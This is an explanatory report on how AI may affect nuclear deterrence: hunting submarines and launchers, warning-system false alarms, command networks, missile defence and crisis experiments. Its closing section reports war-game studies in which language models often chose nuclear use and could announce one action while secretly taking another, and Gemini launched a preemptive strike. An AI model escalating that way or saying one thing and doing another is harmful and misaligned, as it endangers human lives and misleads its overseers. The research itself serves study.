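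The drone also has to report what it finds. It must surface or send up a buoy to use radio. If it signals with sound, the message takes about 11 minutes to travel 1,000 kilometres and may reveal the drone. Better batteries and relay stations would help, but a tracking network would need them across a very large area.

### Why an attacker must find every submarine at once

One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one may still face disastrous retaliation. If a country has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. If the chance for each is 99 per cent, the chance of finding all ten is about 90 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of finding them all, the attacker needs about a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one.

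The attacker must also know all ten positions at the same moment and then sink the submarines before they can fire. If it has a 99 per cent chance of finding each submarine and a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one it finds, its chance of sinking all ten is 54 per cent.

These figures hold only if the detections are independent. If one new sensor either finds every submarine or misses them all, a 90 per cent chance of finding each submarine is also a 90 per cent chance of finding the whole fleet. The attacker is then more likely to find every submarine than if the detections were independent, but still has a 10 per cent chance of missing them all and suffering full retaliation.

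A smaller fleet is easier to find in full. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of finding each of three submarines at sea has a 73 per cent chance of finding them all. Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest to carry out. Most submarines would be in port, and Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in garrison.

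Spies and satellites have been counting missile garrisons for decades. The CIA's declassified *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary* projected that 29 Soviet bases would have 264 garages for launchers of the SS-20, an intermediate-range missile, once construction was finished. An attacker that strikes before the launchers leave their garages does not need to track them on the road.

### Can the countries hiding weapons keep up?

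Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, think mobile missiles and submarines can probably stay hidden. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours in 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, they accept that AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search, but they expect the threatened country to respond, often with simple methods.

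The defender could hang netting over roads, dig tunnels, build decoys and move launchers at night. Its navy could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. In a crisis, it might shoot down the satellites watching its launchers. None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's, and each leaves the attacker less certain that it has found every launcher and submarine.

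Winter-Levy and Lalwani also doubt that a president would act on the result. The president would have to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons, relying on an AI system to have located every enemy weapon, with no way to test beforehand whether it had. If 5 per cent of Russia's or China's arsenal survived, the damage could still be enormous. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes a view close to Bundy's, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

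Pimpale replies that countermeasures take time and money, and a country far behind in AI may run out of both. In his view, disarming strikes have been impractical mainly because the sensors and weapons cost too much. If AI did most of the design, testing and paperwork, the leading country might build them for a tenth of the price while its rival still paid the old price. He thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s, and that a country with a large enough lead could be ready to strike within two to five years.

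Pimpale's evidence for the fall in cost comes from the accounts of two rocket companies. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. Even if AI eliminated both, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require cutting the cost of building and launching the rockets by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks much of that cost also comes from mental work or overpriced parts. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost a few thousand.

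The cheapest countermeasures are a problem for his argument. Suppose a $100,000 decoy forces the attacker to use one more $1 million missile. If the missile's cost fell tenfold, to $100,000, the attacker would still only break even. To give the attacker a clear advantage, AI would have to make decoys easy to recognise, not just make missiles cheaper.

Pimpale's argument about timing is stronger. Winter-Levy agrees that dangerous gaps could open if AI improves faster than other countries can adapt. He also notes that a country could improve its analysis of images and intercepted messages without its rivals noticing. Rivals can't observe better software the way they can observe a new radar satellite, so they may not know that they need more decoys.

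Pruet and colleagues illustrate the same problem with submarines. They ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the world would have made a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, sensors would be 50 years more advanced than planners might have expected them to be when that submarine retired.

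This is a scenario, not a forecast, and Pruet and colleagues say they avoid predicting timelines. The scenario does not specify which sensor would improve or by how much. Because of the cube rule, a century of progress in magnetic sensors might bring only a modest gain in range. Submarine designers could also use AI, but their improvements would have to wait for new submarines or refits of old ones, while a navy could add new software to its existing microphones much sooner. That difference makes temporary vulnerability more plausible than permanent vulnerability.

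None of these 2026 works reports a test in which AI tracked real launchers or submarines that were trying to hide. Pimpale calls his longer study qualitative, because much of the information needed for a full calculation is secret. For now, physics and cost are good reasons to expect submarines to stay hard to find. Mobile launchers look more vulnerable, especially in small countries where they have few roads to use and rivals can fly drones nearby.

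### Being vulnerable and believing it

A government may overestimate or underestimate how safe its weapons are, and its rival may misjudge how many of those weapons it could find. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes early periods of "hype" in which people think a technology works better than it does. Later they may trust it too little. He thinks states confident that they can retaliate will be less likely to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces, but says there is not yet enough evidence to test such arguments.

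During a period of AI hype, both sides could overestimate how well the same system finds missiles. The country that owns it might think a first strike would succeed, and its rival might conclude that its own missiles would not survive one. Either belief could make an attack more likely, even if a well-made decoy would fool the system.

The owner would also struggle to reassure its rival. Inspectors can count launchers but cannot easily tell how well another country's software recognises them, and revealing the software's limits would help the rival to hide. Loss expects military planners to assume the worst in these conditions. Pimpale thinks they might build more weapons, rely more heavily on launch on warning, or attack the AI industry that threatens them, even before anyone has built a working system.

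An imperfect search system can still be dangerous in a crisis. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument about uncertainty is weaker once leaders make Wohlstetter's comparison between striking and being struck. Loss warns that leaders who believe an enemy attack is imminent might accept a strike that is "good enough" to limit the damage. The American goal of destroying 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet mobile missiles makes sense only by this reasoning. If damage rose in proportion to the number of missiles that survived, a strike that destroyed 75 per cent of them would look worthwhile once the chance of an enemy attack passed 25 per cent. The real threshold would be higher, because the first few missiles to arrive do the most damage.

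Better surveillance can also calm a crisis. Fetter and Sankaran point out that satellites make it easier to see what a rival is doing, which makes surprise less likely and may prevent exaggerated fears. A government that can see its rival's launchers still in their garages has less reason to expect an attack.

But the same pictures may create pressure to attack once the garage doors open. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker would not need to track launchers continuously if it could see them preparing to leave. If it thought war was imminent, it would have a reason to strike before they dispersed. Knowing this, the launchers' owner would have a reason to send them out earlier in the crisis, perhaps while its rival was still undecided.

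## AI in warning, command networks and missile defence

A missile that survives a first strike is useful for retaliation only if somebody orders its launch and it gets past the enemy's defences. Governments have used computers to detect attacks and pass on orders since the early Cold War, and some of those computers have raised false alarms. AI could make warning faster and more accurate, but it could also make mistakes that the people on duty find harder to recognise.

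### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's rocket motor soon after launch, and ground radars to track the missile minutes later. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts.

On 9 November 1979, screens at all four posts showed what looked like an all-out Soviet attack. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. At least ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

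The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow fed a simulated Soviet attack into the live display. A later posting by the Archive says that the screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD took eight minutes to reach an assessment. Investigators spent four months looking for the cause, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that they could not reproduce the exact failure.

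The next serious alarm began at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more 18 seconds later. Officers there phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The warning disappeared and came back, this time showing intercontinental missiles. Then the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched missiles too.

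Within minutes, officers at every post had decided the warning was false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack and differed from post to post. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again.

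The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent out a message in the same format as an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD's officers could not see the mistake because they had no screen that showed what NORAD was sending. Engineers later added a screen and changed the format of the test message. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

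Minor alarms were routine. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, about detections that might have been a threat to North America. They moved to the next stage, which brought in more senior commanders, only four times, and never reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president.

One alarm may have come close to doing so. Robert Gates wrote that President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was woken by a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles and then got a second call reporting 2,200. He was a minute from phoning Carter when a third call told him that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive first dated the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to 3 June 1980. Declassified notes have since raised doubts about whether the calls happened as Brzezinski remembered.

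### How dangerous were they?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged them to be false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown similarly told Carter that he expected more false alarms but trusted "human safeguards" to stop them from getting out of control.

The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. He argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarm had come during a political crisis or at the same time as a Soviet missile test. This worry was realistic, because in March 1980 Soviet forces test-fired missiles from the Kuril Islands, and one missile's projected path covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, told Brzezinski that the resulting conference had lasted five minutes, until it was clear that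 the missiles had landed in Kamchatka. If NORAD's chip had failed during those five minutes, the false message would have seemed to match the sensor data.

The officers in June 1980 had good reasons to doubt the warning, so luck does not fully explain the outcome. But they had those reasons because the error was crude, and random twos are easy to distrust. The simulation of November 1979 looked like a real attack because programmers had designed it to.

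A false alarm can also frighten the other side. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert in response. A US defence official replied only that he hoped the Soviet system had similar safeguards. Gromyko had described this danger in 1958, when he imagined two bomber fleets meeting over the Arctic.

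### One officer's judgement in 1983

In September 1983, during the war scare, a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide within minutes what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a malfunction, which investigators later blamed on sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov said he had doubted the Americans would start a war with so few missiles.

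The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) overstates Petrov's role when it claims that only his doubt stopped the Soviet Union from launching its missiles. Petrov did not have the authority to launch, and if he had reported an attack, his superiors might also have doubted the warning or waited for radar to confirm it. But they would have had less time and a much more alarming message from their own warning centre.

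The American officers in 1980 could compare several displays and two kinds of sensor. Petrov had to rely much more on his idea of what an American attack would look like. That idea was plausible, but nobody had tested it. An enemy who wanted to destroy a few command posts might well have begun with a handful of missiles.

### Perimeter and the fear of losing the leadership

Soviet leaders also feared that an American attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. Their engineers built a system called Perimeter to get the order out anyway, and first tested it in 1984. The National Interest's *Dead Hand* says that it stayed semi-dormant unless a high official switched it on in a crisis.

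Accounts differ on how much happened automatically after that. The National Security Archive describes Perimeter as semi-automatic. The system monitored for signs such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. If it detected these, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos. Horowitz reports disagreement about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most of the accounts he cites, launch authority passed to local commanders if the General Staff did not respond.

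How well the officers in the bunker protected against a mistake depended mostly on how much choice they had. If they could refuse to fire, one of them might have acted as Petrov did, but if they were under orders to fire as soon as the conditions were met, their presence added little protection. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair was uneasy that the system combined so much automation with so few people.

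Yarynich and Zheleznyakov, two Russians whom *Wired* interviewed in 2009, said that Perimeter made war less likely. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes their explanation that it was supposed to restrain the Soviet Union's own "hotheads". A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the attack was real and killed him.

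This is a sensible answer to the problem Admiral Burke described, in which leaders must either fire on doubtful information or risk losing the chance to fire. Perimeter also required more evidence than the arrangement Wohlstetter and Rowen had rejected, under which forces would fire merely because they had lost contact. Still, people connected with a weapon have reasons to describe it as a safety device, and we don't know whether Soviet leaders would have waited.

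Perimeter could not make up for missiles destroyed on the ground. In Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, the retired Russian general Viktor Yesin says the system still works and has even improved, but that Russia would have little left to launch after a first strike.

### How AI could help or harm early warning

Faster warning would give leaders more time to decide. According to Gates, Brzezinski believed the president would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. Suppose a submarine's missile takes ten minutes to arrive, officers need four minutes to assess the warning, and the launch order takes another three. The president then has three minutes to decide. If AI cut the assessment to one minute, the president would have six. Horowitz thinks extra minutes could let leaders reason more carefully and make them less likely to launch in response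 to a false warning.

AI might also be better at distinguishing missiles from things that resemble them. In 1980, American satellites compared the heat they detected with earlier recordings of Soviet launches, and natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground sometimes produced similar readings. Better recognition would ease Schelling's trade-off between missing attacks and raising false alarms, though a government would still have to decide how much evidence to require before acting.

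Horowitz warns that engineers would have to train such a system on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones to learn from. Missile tests and space launches provide real data on single rockets, but nobody has recordings of hundreds of missiles launched together while the enemy jams radars and attacks satellites. A system might therefore be excellent at identifying a launch but much less reliable at judging whether a war has begun.

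An enemy or a third party could try to deceive the system by hacking it or feeding its sensors false signals. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater accepted that officers had handled the stray data well, but noted an air of confusion afterwards. They asked whether the same officers could have recognised a real attack just after a false alarm. An attacker might cause a few obvious errors first so that people would distrust the next warning.

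People may trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which participants who did a monitoring task with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than those who had no aid. They missed events the computer did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when their training and other fully reliable information contradicted it. Horowitz also cites the Patriot air defence system, whose operators fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 after trusting its mistaken identifications.

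An officer deciding whether to start a nuclear war might be far more sceptical than the participants in those experiments, who faced no such decision. But fewer false alarms could weaken that scepticism. American officers in 1980 dealt with a possible threat about twice a week and knew that all the previous ones had been harmless. If AI had removed 99 per cent of those cases, they would have seen only one or two in 18 months. An officer who had never seen the system make a mistake might find it much harder to doubt.

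Horowitz therefore suggests that a little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning. He and Lauren Kahn have found that people who know only a little about AI are especially likely to overestimate it, which makes training important. Training also has limits, because officers can practise with false alarms and simulations but never with a real attack.

Separate systems can protect against errors that people fail to notice. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each produce one convincing false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes. If the two are independent, the chance that their alarms overlap in a given year is about one in 26,000. But if one AI system combines both sets of data before anyone sees them, a single error in that system could make both networks appear to have detected an attack.

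In the false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, the sensors were working, and the faults were in computers that processed or passed on the information. An AI system that merged sensor data would sit at the same point in the network. It would be safest if officers also kept the separate sensor displays, because they could then check its conclusion against data it had not processed.

### Faster wars and earlier launches

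Using AI in conventional weapons could take away the time gained by using it in early warning. If software helps armies find targets and coordinate attacks much faster, a government may fear that it will be defeated, or its leaders killed, before it can make a considered decision about nuclear weapons. Horowitz thinks this fear could lead a government to adopt launch on warning or to let commanders fire nuclear weapons without further permission.

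The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) also warns that AI could push states towards launch on warning, and that conventional weapons with AI could attack nuclear command networks directly. Even countries without nuclear weapons might gain this ability, so a nuclear-armed state could have to worry about more enemies.

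This pressure existed long before AI. Blair argues that the United States weakened its safeguards in the late 1970s, when it made launching under attack part of its war plans. Before then, it had placed more weight on confirming that a Soviet attack was in progress or had already occurred. Kimball notes that the American and Russian presidents both keep the option of launching before they can confirm an attack.

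Faster conventional war may not change much. Nuclear-armed states already plan for losing a conventional war, as Horowitz points out, and their missile submarines could survive a quick defeat on land. The danger is greater where nuclear and conventional forces share the same radars, satellites or communication lines. An attacker might destroy a radar to help its own aircraft, and the victim might see the loss as the first step in a nuclear attack.

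### Do secure states take fewer risks with AI?

Horowitz predicts that states confident in their second strike will take fewer risks with AI, because they gain little from a risky system that might act faster. A government that expects to lose its weapons or leaders in the first few minutes of an attack may think the risk is worth taking.

Horowitz cites American officials' lack of enthusiasm for AI in core nuclear tasks as one example. In 2016 the general in charge of US nuclear bombers said he wanted a crew on board the new B-21. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted by automation, because they see their forces as vulnerable. He also points to Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear torpedo that could in theory wait near an enemy coast for years. Experts disagree about how close Poseidon is to deployment.

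Russia does not fit the theory well. It has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, including missile submarines and mobile launchers, so its ability to retaliate should be fairly secure. Horowitz attributes its interest to weak conventional forces, which may lead it to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. That is plausible, but it is a different cause from doubt about the ability to retaliate.

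He also suggests that authoritarian leaders may favour automation because they do not trust their soldiers to obey. Russia and North Korea are both authoritarian, so their behaviour could support either explanation. A more useful test case would be an insecure democracy or an authoritarian state that felt completely safe.

The Cold War gives the theory some support, but also suggests that it needs changing. Soviet leaders built Perimeter because they feared for their command system, even though they had thousands of warheads. The United States planned to launch under attack even though its submarines were hard to find. Both countries could probably have retaliated after a first strike, but each adopted a riskier procedure because one important part of its forces looked vulnerable. Confidence in the arsenal as a whole may therefore not be enough to keep a country from adopting such procedures.

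Nobody outside government can measure this confidence directly, and no state is known to have given AI control of a nuclear launch, so the prediction has not been properly tested. If he is right, AI that tracks missiles could create a further danger by giving the country whose missiles it threatens a stronger reason to automate its own warning or launch system. Its rival would then have to worry more about an accidental attack. In Schelling's terms, making a surprise attack more valuable would also make a mistaken attack more likely.

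### What governments have promised

France, Britain and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control such decisions. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call the Chinese commitment a valuable first step. Horowitz lists four countries as having ruled out AI in key nuclear decisions, and Russia is not among them.

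According to *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), the US Congress stated as policy in its defence act for 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's order, or the checks that an order is genuine. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decisions but would always keep a human "in the loop".

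These promises are weaker than they may sound. The agreement between Biden and Xi is not binding. The final text of a broader American declaration on military AI, which 60 countries have endorsed, does not mention nuclear weapons, although an early draft did. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says the declaration remains in place but seems to receive little attention.

The same publication says that the United States, Russia and China are adding AI to their nuclear infrastructure "at speed". Scharre and Depp dispute this for the United States. In June 2026 they wrote that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses of AI lower priority than intelligence, planning and office work. They mention cybersecurity for nuclear command networks as an exception.

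Part of this disagreement may be about what counts as a nuclear system. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its formal launch decisions, but considered indirect use almost certain. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary intelligence networks feed into them. A president might receive a human-written report without knowing that AI had chosen the evidence in it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.

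A promise to keep a human in the loop does not require that person to have enough time, or any information besides the AI's conclusion. In June 1980, the officers could reject NORAD's message because some of their information came directly from the sensors. A better promise would require both time and other information, but it would be harder to verify, because inspectors cannot easily observe how much of a decision software has already made.

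There is more agreement about AI's role in launch decisions than about its role in giving advice. Kimball told a meeting of Nobel laureates in July 2026 that governments should assert human control over nuclear weapons (*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, 2026). Peters, in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), wants the Pentagon to use language models to help it understand how a conflict might escalate. War games can help test whether the models give good advice about escalation.

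Horowitz suggests an agreement to share information about accidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Sharing this information might stop one side from mistaking a software failure for an attack. He expects a formal ban on automatic launch to be harder to negotiate with the countries that most fear for their leaders' survival, because they would gain the most from automatic launch.

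### Attacks on the command network

An attacker that could stop a launch order from arriving would not need to destroy the missile. The United States is replacing old analogue equipment in its command network with digital systems, which are faster and easier to connect. Hays warns that they are also more exposed to hackers.

AI could make such attacks easier. Security experts whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI could undermine defences through cyberattacks. Shanahan thinks AI agents, which can act across networks without direct supervision, would pose enormous risks in nuclear operations, and that cyber weaknesses would add to those risks.

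An AI system that could take over a well-protected company network without human help might still be unable to break into a nuclear command network. A nuclear network may have separate channels and old equipment that an outsider cannot reach or study. An attacker would also have to disable the network at the right moment, and would get no second attempt if a backup radio still worked.

Even so, once rivals have such systems, a government cannot be as sure that its network is safe. Even if it fixes every weakness it finds, it won't know whether a rival's AI has found others. If it discovers an intruder during a crisis, it may not be able to tell whether the intruder is gathering intelligence or preparing to block an order. AI can also help defenders look for weaknesses, which Scharre and Depp say is the nuclear use of AI that is still making progress.

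### When a shield looks like part of an attack

Kent and Thaler found that even a weak missile defence can make a first strike more attractive. Suppose a country has 1,000 warheads and its enemy can shoot down 50. If the country fires all of them, 950 get through. But if the enemy strikes first and leaves it with only 60, ten get through. The same defence stops 5 per cent of a full attack and 83 per cent of a weakened retaliation, so the country may see the defence as preparation for a first strike.

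AI could improve a defence of a given size by assigning interceptors to targets more efficiently. Suppose 50 interceptors face 50 warheads, and each has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the warhead it is aimed at. If each interceptor is aimed at a different warhead, about ten warheads get through. If each interceptor's target is picked at random, several interceptors go to some warheads and none to others, and about 22 warheads get through.

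Recognising decoys could matter much more. If ten warheads arrived among 90 decoys and the defence, with the same 50 interceptors, could not tell the objects apart, it could aim at only half of them, and about six warheads would get through. If software could identify every warhead, the defence could aim five interceptors at each one, and there would be only about a 0.3 per cent chance that any got through. A rival might therefore worry about better software even when the number of interceptors stays the same. This calculation assumes that recognition is perfect and that interceptors fail independently, and the attacker would work hard to make its decoys convincing.

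The United States is building a national missile defence called Golden Dome. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for protection against attacks from both major and smaller powers. In September 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, described more limited priorities. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage would combine existing defences against small "rogue" states and surprise attacks on American leaders. The Pentagon wants the first stage working by 2028 and a second stage, using newer technology, by 2035.

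The most disputed part of Golden Dome would put interceptors in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes them as satellites that would ram missiles while the missiles' engines were still burning. The engines burn for only a few minutes, so software would probably have to make most of the firing decision. Scoles (2026) notes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* that these weapons do not yet exist. Many would be needed because most satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. If 2 per cent were within reach of a launch site, stopping ten missiles fired together would take at least 500 satellites.

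Twelve companies passed a first round of ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. There is little public evidence of what AI contributes. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) says the plans include data centres in orbit. Marcia Holmes, Golden Dome's deputy director, said in November that the programme's command software had passed several tests "with flying colors". However, DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) found details of those tests hard to obtain.

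The programme may also run out of money or political support. Guetlein puts its cost at $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out Trump's full order. In November, Senate appropriators criticised the Pentagon's reliance on one-off funding and proposed a different budget. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reports doubts that the next president will keep the programme.

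A defence that protected only American leaders could make a crisis safer, because they would have less need to launch on warning. But Russia and China cannot be sure that the programme will stop there. Because new missiles take years to build, they may respond to the plans for 2035 well before they know whether the system works. According to The National Interest, Soviet leaders in the 1980s similarly feared that the United States might strike first and then shoot down their remaining missiles, and Perimeter was part of their response.

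## Experiments and simulated crises with people and AI models

Unlike historians studying real crises, experimenters can design a game in which nobody gains by attacking, see whether people attack anyway, and then change one rule at a time. But the players risk only small sums of money or, if they are AI models, nothing.

### When people attack out of fear

In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) let two players attack each other, though neither could gain by it. An attack cost the attacker a little and the victim much more, so the players did best if nobody attacked. A sizeable share still attacked. Simunovic and colleagues also sorted players into arbitrary groups, but this did not change how often players attacked someone who might threaten them.

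Suppose each player starts with $15, an attack costs the attacker $1 and the victim $10, and whoever attacks first disarms the other. Two self-interested players who trust each other's judgement should both hold back and keep their $15. But a player who waits loses $10 if the other attacks, so a player who thinks the chance of that is above 10 per cent does better on average by attacking first.

In *The Preemptive Strike Game*, a thesis on the same work, Simunovic calls holding back clearly the better choice and argues that people attack even when it is unreasonable to expect an attack. Both claims depend on what other people do. With the payoffs above, a self-interested player who knows that more than a tenth of players attack quickly should attack too. The fear of attack is then accurate, although it is also what makes the game dangerous.

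*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (2017) tested whether fear or spite, the enjoyment of hurting a stranger, could explain the attacks. In its experiment with 176 participants, only fear led to attacks. *What Makes People Go to War?*, by Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk, also attributes preemptive attacks between groups to defensive intentions. In Song's *Preemptive Strikes or not* (2023), however, a possible threat from another group made people intensely afraid without changing how often they struck first.

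In the game in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014), two players build up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less from then on and can no longer strike back. Abbink and de Haan used four versions of the game to separate the effects of spite, fear of the other player's spite, and trust. They found no pure spite, but players strongly feared it from each other. Mutual trust made players considerably less hostile.

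A small fear becomes more serious when the game is repeated, because the risk adds up over the rounds and a player has more to lose as earnings grow.

These experiments count against Schelling's assumption that two sides will choose peace if both can see it is best for them. They fit better with the later models in which small doubts about the other side are enough to cause an attack. However, the players cannot end the danger by making a concession, and Powell expected restraint mainly because states can. The subjects are also typically students playing for small sums, and a person who would spend a dollar to feel safe might not start a war for the same reason.

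### War games with experienced players

Professional war games use more realistic crises and more experienced players, but organisers can rarely repeat them often enough to learn what caused the result. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) describes Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. The game shocked its participants and helped to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. But one game cannot show whether another group of players would have reached the same outcome.

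*Algorithmic Stability*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a more controlled test. In early 2023, staff at the research institute ran games simulating crises between nuclear powers, with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The staff randomly varied what players knew about how far a rival had built AI into its national security system. These differences in knowledge had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

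The finding is a reason not to assume that merely mentioning a rival's AI will frighten experts into attacking, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. For example, if players attacked in two of ten games with one briefing and four of ten with another, chance could easily explain the difference. The games also varied the rival's use of AI in general, which is much less alarming than a report that the rival has located all of the player's missile submarines. A closer test of the fear of surprise attack would give some players that report and tell others that their submarines were still hidden.

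Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, which Payne cites, suggest that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because humans have less control over it. A government could use such a system to deter an attack, but the loss of control would also make a false alarm more dangerous.

### Language models in command

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. According to Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, they tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and a version of Llama 2. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but chose peaceful actions more often than escalation and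 rarely launched nuclear attacks.

The best-known study of newer models is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced.

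The models chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The table shows how often each model reached three of the higher levels.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
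| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, and it did so once. Simulated accidents sometimes raised a nuclear-level choice by one to three steps, which is how GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to nuclear threats in its headline. Payne also reports at least some tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games (20 of 21). In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

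The figure of 95 per cent is so high partly because the models have many chances to use nuclear weapons in each game. The average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. Even if each decision carried only a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, independently of the others, 47 per cent of games would include at least one nuclear attack. But the number of chances does not fully explain the 95 per cent, so the models still used nuclear weapons often.

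### Did the models strike because they were afraid?

One of Payne's scenarios closely resembles Schelling's problem. According to the prompt, the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear attack, and whoever struck first would probably survive, while whoever hesitated faced annihilation.

The models reacted very differently. Gemini launched a full nuclear attack on the fourth turn, writing that "the window for preemptive action is closing". Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, noting that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". It later wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a coming attack. Claude eventually won that game against Gemini. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, which the accident rule turned into full nuclear war.

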